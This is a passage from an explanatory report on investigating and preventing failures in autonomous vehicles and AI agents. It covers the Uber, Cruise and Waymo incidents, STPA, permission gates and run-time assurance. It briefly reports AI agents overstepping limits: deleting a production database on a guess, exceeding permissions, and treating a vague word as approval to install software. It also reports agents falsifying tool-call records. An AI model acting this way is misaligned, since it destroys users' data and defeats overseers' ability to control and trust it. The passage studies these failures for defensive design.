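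The formula for a first stage also gives the number of encounters needed. If the true violation rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no violations in 3,000 encounters would be only about 5%, so seeing none is good evidence that the rate is lower. With one violation, Waymo would need about 4,700 encounters to support the same conclusion.

Waymo's logs could supply the number of encounters, and bus cameras could provide an independent count of violations in districts that have them. Investigators should also compare cars with and without the fix over the same weeks, because a change in routes or school timetables would then affect both groups. Waymo's staged rollout in November 2025 made this comparison possible, but 12 days probably produced too few incidents for a conclusive result.

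A fix can also cause new problems. Waymo made its cars less ready to move out of the way, so investigators should check whether the cars now block buses or other priority vehicles more often.

All of this takes time, and the company has to decide what its cars may do in the meantime. When Waymo's cars had trouble with freeway construction zones in 2026, the company restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the root causes, according to the NHTSA recall report (2026). In the school bus case, it kept its cars running during the hours when Austin's schools had asked it to stop.

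## What holding back would have meant

If Waymo had paused its service during Austin's school bus hours, it would have lost some trips but might have prevented some violations. Investigators make the same kind of comparison when they work out how a system should have held back. Texas law determined this for the car on East Oltorf Street, but investigators usually have to argue for an answer.

### When to intervene

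They can build the argument in four steps:

1. Fix the moment of decision, a point at which a different choice could still have changed the result. One accident may have several.
2. List only what the system or person could have known at that moment. Leaving out the outcome limits hindsight bias.
3. Name the options that were open: wait, stop, ask, refuse, or keep the last good state.
4. Estimate the result of each option, both if the danger was real and if it was not.

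The fourth step leads to a simple rule. Let p be the probability of danger, F the cost of a needless intervention and M the cost of a missed one. A system that intervenes pays F whenever there was no danger, so its average cost is (1 − p) × F. A system that carries on pays M whenever there was danger, for an average of p × M. Intervening is better when p × M is the larger of the two, which works out as

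p > F / (F + M)

If F is 1 and M is 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. The system should then intervene even though about 99 of every 100 interventions at that level of risk will be unnecessary.

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database later described its belief that the deletion was harmless as a guess. Suppose asking the developer would have taken half an hour, and rebuilding the data 500 hours. Asking was then worthwhile if the chance of harm was above 0.1%, so the agent needed to be 99.9% sure that the deletion was harmless before going ahead without asking.

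The rule assumes that intervening always prevents the harm. If intervening prevents only a share e of the harm, the threshold becomes F / (F + e × M), which is about 2% when e is one half. The rule also assumes that intervening does no damage when the danger is real, which is sometimes false.

People mostly argue about how bad each error is. A death and a traffic delay have no common unit, and the threshold falls from 9% to 0.1% as M rises from 10 to 1,000 times F. The errors also harm different people, since a company pays for lost trips while a pedestrian suffers the missed emergency. A needless intervention can itself be dangerous. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's self-driving test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Nobody has published how many of those 25 followed needless braking, but the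 list would give an engineer reason to worry about needless braking.

### A second without braking in Tempe

That worry shaped the software in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at 9:58 p.m., away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 45 mph with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified her.

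| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
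| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors had detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not tell that she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

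When avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software held off for one second. Uber called this "action suppression". The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard or find another path, and the operator time to take over. Uber told the NTSB it had added the delay because false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres.

Pausing to check an alarm is useful only if there is still time to act on the result. During the one-second pause, the car kept moving towards the woman at more than 40 mph and covered about 19 metres. By then, braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent the crash. The software was also designed not to brake hard merely to reduce the speed of impact if the permitted braking could not avoid a collision altogether. That choice is much harder to defend than the pause, because the hazard had persisted through the check and even a partial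 reduction in speed might have saved her life.

Removing the delay alone might not have been enough. If the car had braked at the software's maximum of 7 metres per second squared from the moment the delay began, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 18 mph instead of 39. But the software also limited how quickly braking could increase, so the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph.

Braking earlier could have done more. At 3.9 seconds before impact the car was 243 feet away, and steady braking at about 2.7 metres per second squared, well under half the maximum, would have stopped it short of her. The software did not predict a collision at that point, but it had already classified the same object in two different ways, which was evidence that its prediction was unreliable. Slowing gently for an object it could not identify would have had a low F, because gentle braking is much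 less likely than an emergency stop to cause a crash behind. It would therefore have been justified at a much lower probability of danger.

Volvo and Uber each offered a counterfactual. Volvo simulated its factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off while its own software was driving. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. However, the simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was at the top of the speed range for which Volvo had designed its pedestrian braking. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than Volvo's simulation because Uber had revised the software with this crash in mind.

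The remaining safeguard was the operator. Video shows that she spent 34% of the moving part of the trip looking down towards the place where she had put her phone. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Dashboard video shows Herzberg for only the last two seconds, but investigators who visited the road at the same hour found that visibility was considerably better than in the recording.

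The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of operators and its failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors. Even an attentive operator would have had a difficult task, because no alert sounded when the suppression began. For that second, braking depended on someone who did not know that the software was withholding it. After the crash, Uber modified the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision.

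### The safe stop that dragged a pedestrian

The software in the Tempe crash should have intervened sooner, but on 2 October 2023 a robotaxi in San Francisco caused harm by moving when it should have stayed still. The car belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise (2024) later released a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

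At about 9:29 p.m. a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her with a front wheel. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Two errors led to the second movement. The lidar, which measures distance with laser light, had little view of the woman just before the impact, and the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. After a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed put, but after a side collision it was meant to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but the map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software moved the car again to reach the lane.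 Exponent calls the first error the root cause and the second a contributing factor. Both appear to pass the counterfactual test, since the car would presumably have stayed where it was if either error had not occurred.

The decision came during the brief stop. By then the software had detected a collision. It treated anything it hit other than a motor vehicle as a possible person, and it had classified the woman correctly until 0.3 seconds before the impact. But it no longer had an accurate position for her. A side camera showed her legs, but the software did not track them.

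The car could have waited briefly for remote staff, who had a connection to it within about five seconds, while it was still pulling over. Dragging someone is far more than 100 times as bad as briefly blocking a lane, but even at that ratio, the car should have stayed put if the chance of a person being under it was above about 1%. That chance is surely much higher when a car has just hit something that it hasn't located and that may be a person. Exponent itself accepts that an alert human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

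In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) argues that the car should have waited for remote staff even if that disrupted traffic. He suggests that Cruise may have designed the quick pullover in response to intense criticism of earlier incidents in which stranded cars blocked streets. If he is right, pressure to keep traffic moving led the company to underrate the risk of moving the car before remote staff could respond.

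The pullover was an attempt to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that, despite its name, this condition guarantees only a stable stop, and that a car can cause harm before it stops. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* identifies the collision detection software as the faulty component.

The car finally stopped because the woman's body was resisting its movement, which made its wheels turn at different rates. The mismatch put the software into a degraded state that ended the manoeuvre. Otherwise, according to the law firm's review, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

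### Many cautious stops at once

Staying put is also risky when hundreds of cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first send a request for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced these requests during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution".

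Waymo (2026) reported to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. At about 5 p.m., requests began to rise well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

A small shortage of staff can cause long waits. Suppose 70 agents each take 20 seconds to answer a request, so together they handle 210 a minute. If 220 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After 55 minutes, 550 requests are waiting and a new one takes more than two and a half minutes to reach an agent. The waiting cars also block others, which may then need help too.

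Waymo's data show 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The total counts stops, not cars, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The total also includes some stops unrelated to dark signals, such as waits in ordinary traffic.

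The city's figures, by contrast, are probably too low, because emergency staff had more urgent work than recording stalled cars. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others obstructed firefighters going to two fires. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

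For a lone car at a dark junction, asking is sensible because F is a few seconds of delay and M is a crash with cross traffic. But F depends on what the other cars are doing. If F is 1 when the road is quiet and 20 when a stopped car traps other vehicles, and M stays at 100, the threshold rises from about 1% to about 17%. That evening, a rule that suited each car in normal conditions was wrong for the fleet. As with Cloudflare's two proxies, the better way to fail depends on how many machines fail together.

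In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that when robotaxis block one another, clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. He also wants the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard, so that a car would not automatically qualify by merely pausing in a live lane.

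It is more useful to ask what the company should have done than what any one car should have. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage was a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software, and the timeline supports him. Waymo detected dark signals as early as noon, and at about 3 p.m. it began calling cars back because its own facilities had lost power. It could have withdrawn the whole fleet then, while its agents were still keeping up, at the cost of a few hours' fares.

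Waymo replies that its cars had no notable trouble in the first few hours. That is true of most of them, since they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the first fire crew to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 p.m., had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic. The delay in suspending service also mattered because stopping new trips did not clear the roads at once. The SFMTA says reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m.

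Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden surges in requests, and it can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. The alert is the safer change, because marking a region removes some human checks. That saves time, but it is an improvement only if the cars handle dark junctions as well as Waymo believes. Complaints have continued, and KQED reported that a city supervisor later asked for an explanation of a traffic breakdown on 4 July 2026.

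### Comparing the car with an imaginary driver

An investigator can also ask what a human driver would have done in each of these cases. Waymo made this comparison after one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. At about 8:30 a.m. the empty Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school. It turned the corner and drove north at 17 mph past a queue of five vehicles facing the other way. The girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue and hurried across the road between that vehicle and a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

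Waymo argued, based on a model, that an attentive human driver in the same position would have hit her harder. Such a model usually starts the driver at the car's actual speed and position when the hazard appears, adds a human reaction time, applies the brakes and calculates the speed at impact. The result depends heavily on the reaction time.

Exponent's analysis of the Cruise crash shows how heavily. It considers whether a "reasonable human driver" could have avoided the woman by reacting when the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. It assumes 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake, and concludes that such a driver would probably not have avoided her. Together those times exceed 2.9 seconds. But a car that is braking to a stop covers only about half as much ground as one that keeps its speed, so the sum is too pessimistic.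 A rough calculation from Exponent's own figures gives these results for a car at 17.6 mph:

| Reaction time | Result |
|---|---|
| 2.0 seconds | The car stops up to 3 metres short |
| 2.5 seconds | It hits her at about 8 mph |
| 3.0 seconds | It hits her before the driver brakes |

The conclusion therefore holds for a slow driver but not for the quickest one in Exponent's range. Exponent also accepts that some drivers would not have reacted to the Nissan at all.

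Koopman objects that Exponent changes its standard of comparison. It treats the Cruise car as a highly capable robot when the car speeds up towards a crosswalk with a pedestrian in it, as an immature robot when it loses track of her, and as an ordinary human when the question is whether anyone could have stopped in time. While the woman was crossing its lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California's rule that drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk must take care and slow down. A model that starts at the Nissan's impact takes the car's speed as given, so it leaves out the decision to accelerate.

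The same objection applies in Santa Monica. A careful driver might have gone more slowly past a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time, before any child was in view. To illustrate the effect of speed with invented figures, suppose a child appears 6 metres ahead, the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, and a computer reacts in 0.3 seconds while an attentive person takes 0.8.

| Speed beforehand | Impact speed with a computer driving | Impact speed with a person driving |
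|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 5 mph | 17 mph |
| 15 mph | No impact | 13 mph |
| 12 mph | No impact | 5 mph |
| 10 mph | No impact | No impact |

At equal speeds, the computer does much better than a human driver. But a person driving at 10 mph avoids the child, while the computer at 17 mph hits her. Both comparisons are valid, but Waymo made only the first. It is good evidence that the car reacted quickly, but not that it was driving at a suitable speed.

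The Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reports that NHTSA is examining the second question, whether the car showed appropriate caution given the school, the hour and the children nearby. In Waymo's favour, the car was travelling 8 mph below the limit, and many human drivers would probably have driven at least as fast. Police also said early on that the girl had crossed away from a crosswalk and an on-duty crossing guard.

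Investigators could replace that guess with measurements of how fast human drivers pass a similar queue on 24th Street at 8:30 on school mornings. Running the model from the whole range of speeds, instead of from 17 mph alone, would then give a spread of outcomes for typical, careful and careless drivers. Someone would still have to choose which of these drivers a robotaxi should match, and a company has an obvious interest in that choice.

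Under the intervention rule, investigators estimate how much delay slowing down would have caused, so they don't need the imaginary driver. Driving 50 metres at 12 mph instead of 17 adds less than three seconds. If a child runs out once in every 10,000 passes, slowing down every time adds a total of between seven and eight hours for each child who runs out.

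## Designing permissions and fail-safe behaviour

After the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco, investigators had to work out how the cars should have limited their actions. Designers can settle much of this in advance by identifying when an action is dangerous and building gates that block it then. One method is *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which uses the same accident model as CAST but is applied before anything has gone wrong. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides it into four steps.

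### Four steps before the first deletion

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to cut its cloud bill by deleting unneeded storage volumes. Some volumes hold data for the live service and others hold test data.

The analysts first list the losses the company wants to avoid: needed data disappears for good, the live service stops, or money goes on useless storage. They then list the *hazards*, states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions:

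- H1: Needed data exists in no copy that the company can restore.
- H2: A running program cannot reach its storage.
- H3: Unneeded storage stays on the bill.

"The agent makes a mistake" is only one possible cause of a hazard, so it does not belong among the hazards themselves. Analysts who start from it may overlook other causes, such as a storage service that deletes a volume's backups along with the volume. After listing the hazards, analysts turn each one into a constraint. For example, H1 becomes "the company must always be able to restore needed data".

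The second step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back:

engineer → agent → storage service → volumes

Commands go from left to right in the diagram. The engineer gives the agent tasks and approvals, the agent sends delete commands, and the service carries them out. Feedback goes the other way. The service gives the agent a list of volumes with their names and sizes, and the agent reports to the engineer. The diagram shows two gaps in the feedback. The list does not show which programs use each volume, and the engineer learns of a deletion only from the agent.

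Holthaus writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that most developers design a program's commands thoughtfully but spend less time, if any, on its feedback. In one Google analysis, a diagram with only four boxes immediately showed that one program lacked information it needed to make decisions.

In the third step, the analysts look for *unsafe control actions*, using the four types that Leveson also applies to accidents.

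| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The agent does not delete a volume that nobody needs | H3 |
| Wrongly given | The agent deletes a volume while a running program is using it | H2 |
| Badly timed | The agent deletes an old volume before the service has finished copying its data to a new one | H1 |
| Wrong duration | The agent's clean-up job continues after it has deleted every volume on the approved list | H1, H2 |

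Each entry describes the real conditions. If the agent has a false belief about them, that belief is a cause, and analysts record it in the next step. They also keep an entry when a safeguard already exists. In the PocketOS case, one request deleted both the live volume and its backups. A company that had crossed out "deletes the live volume" because it had backups would have missed this case.

The last step is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. The agent's state estimate may be wrong because a live volume has "test" in its name. Its information may be an hour old. Its decision rule may be faulty, for example if it treats any volume unopened for six months as unused, although the accountants open one only once a year. An engineer may have approved the wrong list. The analysts must also consider how a correct command could still do harm, for instance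 if the service deletes all the volume's backups along with it.

This step depends most on the analysts' imagination, and beginners often get stuck. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find missing ones.

### Turning the scenarios into permission rules

The company can now write rules for a program that intercepts each of the agent's commands. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) sorts such rules into four tiers, which would apply to the storage agent as follows.

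| Tier | Rule for the storage agent |
|---|---|
| Block | Never delete a volume that a running program is using, or one with no separate backup |
| Require | Check the volume's use as part of the deletion itself, keep the volume recoverable for seven days, and notify its owner |
| Allow | Delete volumes that the agent created for the current task, up to 20 a day |
| Confirm | For any other volume, ask an engineer, who sees its name, environment and last use as reported by the storage service |

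The daily limit caps the total for each day, and the usage check leaves no gap between checking and acting. The engineer gets information from the service so that it does not depend on the agent.

The tiers save engineers a lot of checking. If the agent proposes 1,000 deletions a month and an engineer needs five minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 83 hours. That falls to less than seven hours if the tiers require confirmation for only 80 of them.

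Doshi and colleagues developed their rules for a calendar agent that resolves clashes between appointments. In their example, the agent moves a work meeting and tells the user's coworkers it did so because the user has an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease. They described the agent, its tools and the rules in Alloy, a language for formal models, and had software search every sequence of steps up to a set length. The software quickly found leaks of private data in the model without the rules but none once the rules were added, and the agent could still move meetings and notify people.

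This strong result applies to the model, but it does not cover a real calendar in which someone has labelled a private appointment as public. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, makes such labels optional. Doshi and colleagues would require tools to declare what they can do, whether their data is confidential and how far to trust their output. They had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on working agents.

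### Handing control to something simpler

Permission rules suit separate actions such as deletions. A vehicle acts continuously, and its designers often cannot prove that the software driving it is safe. *Run-time assurance* lets them use such software anyway, with a simpler system ready to take over. The usual design is the *Simplex architecture*, whose parts *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes:

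- a complex controller, which does the normal work and may be a neural network or a human pilot
- a backup controller simple enough for engineers to verify
- a monitor that watches for approaching danger
- decision logic that chooses whose command to use

The switching rule in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) predicts where the complex controller's command would put the system one step later. The command goes through if that state is safe; otherwise, the backup controller takes over. A safe state has to be one from which the backup could still recover. A car travelling at 45 mph ten metres from a wall is already in an unsafe state, because no controller can prevent the crash.

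For a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle, the backup can simply brake. It must take over while the distance to the obstacle is still at least

D = v × (t + c) + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes work, c the time between the monitor's checks and a the braking rate. At 20 metres per second (45 mph), with a delay of 0.5 seconds, checks every 0.1 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the vehicle travels 12 metres before it slows and 33 metres while braking, so D is about 45 metres. The table gives D for other conditions.

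| Speed | Dry road (a = 6) | Wet road (a = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (22 mph) | 14 m | 23 m |
| 20 m/s (45 mph) | 45 m | 79 m |
| 30 m/s (67 mph) | 93 m | 168 m |

If the monitor is set for a dry road and the road is wet, a vehicle doing 45 mph may still be doing about 32 mph when it reaches the obstacle. Setting the monitor permanently for a wet road makes it intervene more than 30 metres too early on dry days. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off for more complicated machines. A fixed, simple boundary around states from which the backup can recover is quick to check, but it leaves out many other recoverable states.

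In Tempe, Uber's car had already passed this point when its software began the one-second pause.

In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved that checks during operation can replace verifying the backup in advance. In one case study, neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands flew groups of F-16 fighters without collisions. As with the Alloy result, such a proof is only as reliable as its model of the aircraft.

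The best evidence for run-time assurance comes from real F-16s. In their Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the pilot is the complex controller and the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command describes a student who lost consciousness in a dive and was less than four seconds from death. The aircraft rolled upright, climbed and levelled off by itself.

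The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's maker, Lockheed Martin, lists 12 saves and 13 pilots. Each save is a claim that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, and that claim is unusually secure when the pilot is unconscious and the aircraft is diving. It is harder to check the laboratory's estimate that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground.

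Auto GCAS has an advantage over a robotaxi, because pulling up is nearly always right when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. Cruise's car also had a simple manoeuvre for use after a collision, but the car dragged a woman along the road while performing it. The monitor also needs accurate information. If it uses the same faulty state estimate as the complex controller, it will not detect the need to switch.

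The storage agent's fallback is usually to do nothing and tell the engineer. The company can still recover from a bad deletion during the seven-day hold.

### Failure rates and learned software

Engineers also need to know how reliable a safeguard must be. IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, sets four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). For a safeguard that a plant rarely needs, such as an emergency shut-off valve, the levels limit the average probability that it fails when called on:

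| Level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

The main worry is a dangerous failure that nobody notices, such as a valve that has stuck open. Suppose such failures occur at a rate of λ per hour and technicians test the valve every T hours. Just after a test, the probability that the valve has failed is close to zero. It rises to about λT just before the next test, so the average for a single valve with no spare is

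PFD = λ × T / 2

With λ = 0.000002 and a test every year (8,760 hours), the probability of failure on demand is 0.00876, which just meets SIL 2. If the plant needs the valve once every ten years, the valve will fail when needed about once in 1,140 years on average. Testing every two years instead raises the probability to about 0.018, which meets only SIL 1. The formula assumes that each test finds every fault and that repairs take no time. Meeting a SIL also requires satisfying its requirements for the design and the development process, in addition to the probability limit.

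These numbers do not transfer to learned software, because the formula describes parts that fail at random and that technicians can test and repair. Software does not wear out but fails whenever it receives an input it handles wrongly, and a second copy will fail on the same input. IEC 61508 therefore specifies how to develop ordinary programs instead of assigning them a failure rate. But many of its methods rely on tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and nobody can do this for a neural network whose behaviour comes from training.

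An engineer can still measure how often a model fails in tests, but the figure applies only if the tests resemble real use, and a new model, a new tool or an attacker can quickly change real use. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permissions about three times as often in one test as in another, so a designer has no single failure rate for it to put into the formula.

Two other standards deal with this problem without relying on one number. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise in road vehicles even when nothing has broken. Engineers look for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun or a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, that expose a weakness in the design. They classify driving situations as known or unknown and as hazardous or not, then redesign and test the vehicle to reduce both known and unknown hazards. The standard is meant to catch weaknesses like the one in Uber's software in Tempe.

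UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires the company to write a *safety case*, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The standard sets no pass mark, so the outcome depends heavily on how critically the assessors read the argument. But the company must also keep checking its claims after release. If a safety case claimed that a robotaxi always stays stopped for a school bus, each time the robotaxi illegally drove past one would count against the claim, even if nobody was hurt.

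Standards bodies are still working out how to treat AI. In 2024 ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report that gives guidance on functional safety and AI, and ISO published PAS 8800, a provisional specification for AI in road vehicles. Hazard analysis methods need adapting too. *RL-STPA* (2026) argues that the steps of one such method, STPA, map clearly onto engineered components, but that analysts have to reinterpret them for control software that a neural network has learned.

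### Credentials, approvals and delays for agents

Without a reliable failure rate for an agent, a company has to limit what the agent can do when it fails. The most basic way is to restrict its credentials. Instead of giving the storage agent a permanent token for the whole account, a separate program could issue one that permits only the deletion of volume 17 and expires after 15 minutes. Expiry helps most with forgotten tokens. The token that the PocketOS agent found would have been useless if it had expired after the job it was made for. But an agent can still misuse a token before it expires, so the token's permissions must also be narrow.

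An approval can be equally narrow. In Hua and colleagues' insurance scheme, an approval counts only if it came before the action and covers the exact session, tool and inputs. Permission to email Alice one message does not cover a changed message or another recipient. Under this rule, the laboratory agent could not have treated "continué" as permission to install software, because the word did not refer to any particular command. Approval to delete a volume should also lapse if a program starts using the volume after the engineer agrees.

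Two-person approval is useful for rare and serious actions, but it is weaker than it looks. The testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. Two such people working independently would stop only about 25%, and in practice each may check less carefully because the other is there. The second person adds more if the two have different information, for example when one knows the storage system and the other knows which customers use it.

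Delayed deletion lets people catch a mistake after the deletion has been ordered, but only if someone notices it before the delay ends. Google learned this in 2021, according to an article by its engineers published by USENIX, a computing association. A Google program reduced a service's quota of computing resources if the service consistently used less than its quota. The program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and it calculated a new quota well below what the service needed. It held the change for several weeks as a precaution, but nobody had set it up to notify anyone, so the cut took effect and caused a major outage.

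The storage company should therefore notify the volume's owner through a channel that the agent does not control. It should also cut off access to the volume at the start of the hold, so that any program that needs the volume fails while the data can still be recovered. This replaces a permanent loss with a short interruption, which is usually acceptable for a test volume but not for one the live service may need.

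People also need to understand what these controls do. Yan concludes from the 30 failures in coding agents that an interface should show where a permission applies, what stopping the agent has achieved, and which state a recovery will restore. In the cases Yan studied, stopping the agent often prevented the next step but left the user unsure what earlier steps had changed.

### Records that the agent cannot rewrite

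A company may later need to prove what a user approved, and the agent's own record is poor evidence. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of a breach at the AI platform Hugging Face, which found that agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

One scheme takes the record from the software that runs the agent's tools. After each entry, the software calculates a *hash*, a short string that changes if anyone alters the entries it covers, then signs the hash and sends it to the user. It also posts hashes to a public blockchain at intervals. The company keeps the full record private, but a user with the latest signed hash can detect any later change to the entries it covers.

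The company also deposits money to back specific promises, such as never emailing anyone outside a list. A user who suspects a breach files a claim and posts a bond, and an independent verifier checks the record. The company loses the claim if it does not produce a matching record within three days, so it has a reason to keep logs that might count against it.

The scheme covers only rules that a program can check, and it relies on the company to install the recording software honestly. In tests, it wrongly reported violations in about 7% of cases, which would be a serious problem if each false report led to a payment. It compensates users after the harm, so it does not replace a gate.

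### Whether the analysis finds more hazards

Independent studies are less favourable to STPA than the *STPA Handbook*, which claims that in every comparison the method found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and the aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS. They used STPA, fault trees and *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), in which analysts list how each component can fail and work out the effects on the system.

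| Method | Share of all safety requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA took longest but was the most productive per minute, by about 10% over FMEA and 45% over fault trees. It may need even more time than the table shows, because sessions lasted only two hours and the students using STPA nearly filled them. The experiment was small, with one group of seven for each combination of method and system. It also measured how much the students wrote down, because nobody had a complete list of the requirements they should have found.

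Results were closer when experienced analysts applied both methods to a car's collision-avoidance system in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017). STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21. FMEA found eight that STPA missed, which contradicts the handbook's claim. The study reports nine hazards that only STPA found, but its table lists 11. The counts differ because two of STPA's hazards each matched two of FMEA's. STPA gave more detailed causes, while FMEA ranked the risks, which STPA does not do. A different person applied each method, so some of the differences may be due to the analysts. The study reasonably concludes that the methods complement each other.

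Two further studies partly favour STPA. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours it over functional hazard analysis. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis* (2018) found that, for an autonomous boat, a version of STPA could take longer than an FMEA-based method but help analysts find more hazards. None of this shows that companies using STPA have fewer accidents. Google's engineers report that they found hundreds of scenarios with a few weeks of work per analysis and fixed problems before they caused outages. Their experience is useful, but without similar systems that Google left unanalysed, nobody can tell how many outages STPA prevented.

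### What the safeguards cost

STPA takes skill as well as time. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes it as labour-intensive and poorly suited to rapid software development. According to Holthaus, only about half of those who registered for Google's first three-day workshop came, and most people who have attended did not go on to try the method on their own systems.

The gates delay and block legitimate work. During a seven-day hold, the company keeps paying for storage it wanted to remove. A hold is also the wrong rule for a file of leaked passwords or data that the law requires the company to erase at once. An engineer whose disk is full may need to delete something immediately. Doshi and colleagues accept that firm guarantees will make agents less useful, and think some high-stakes work should not involve agents.

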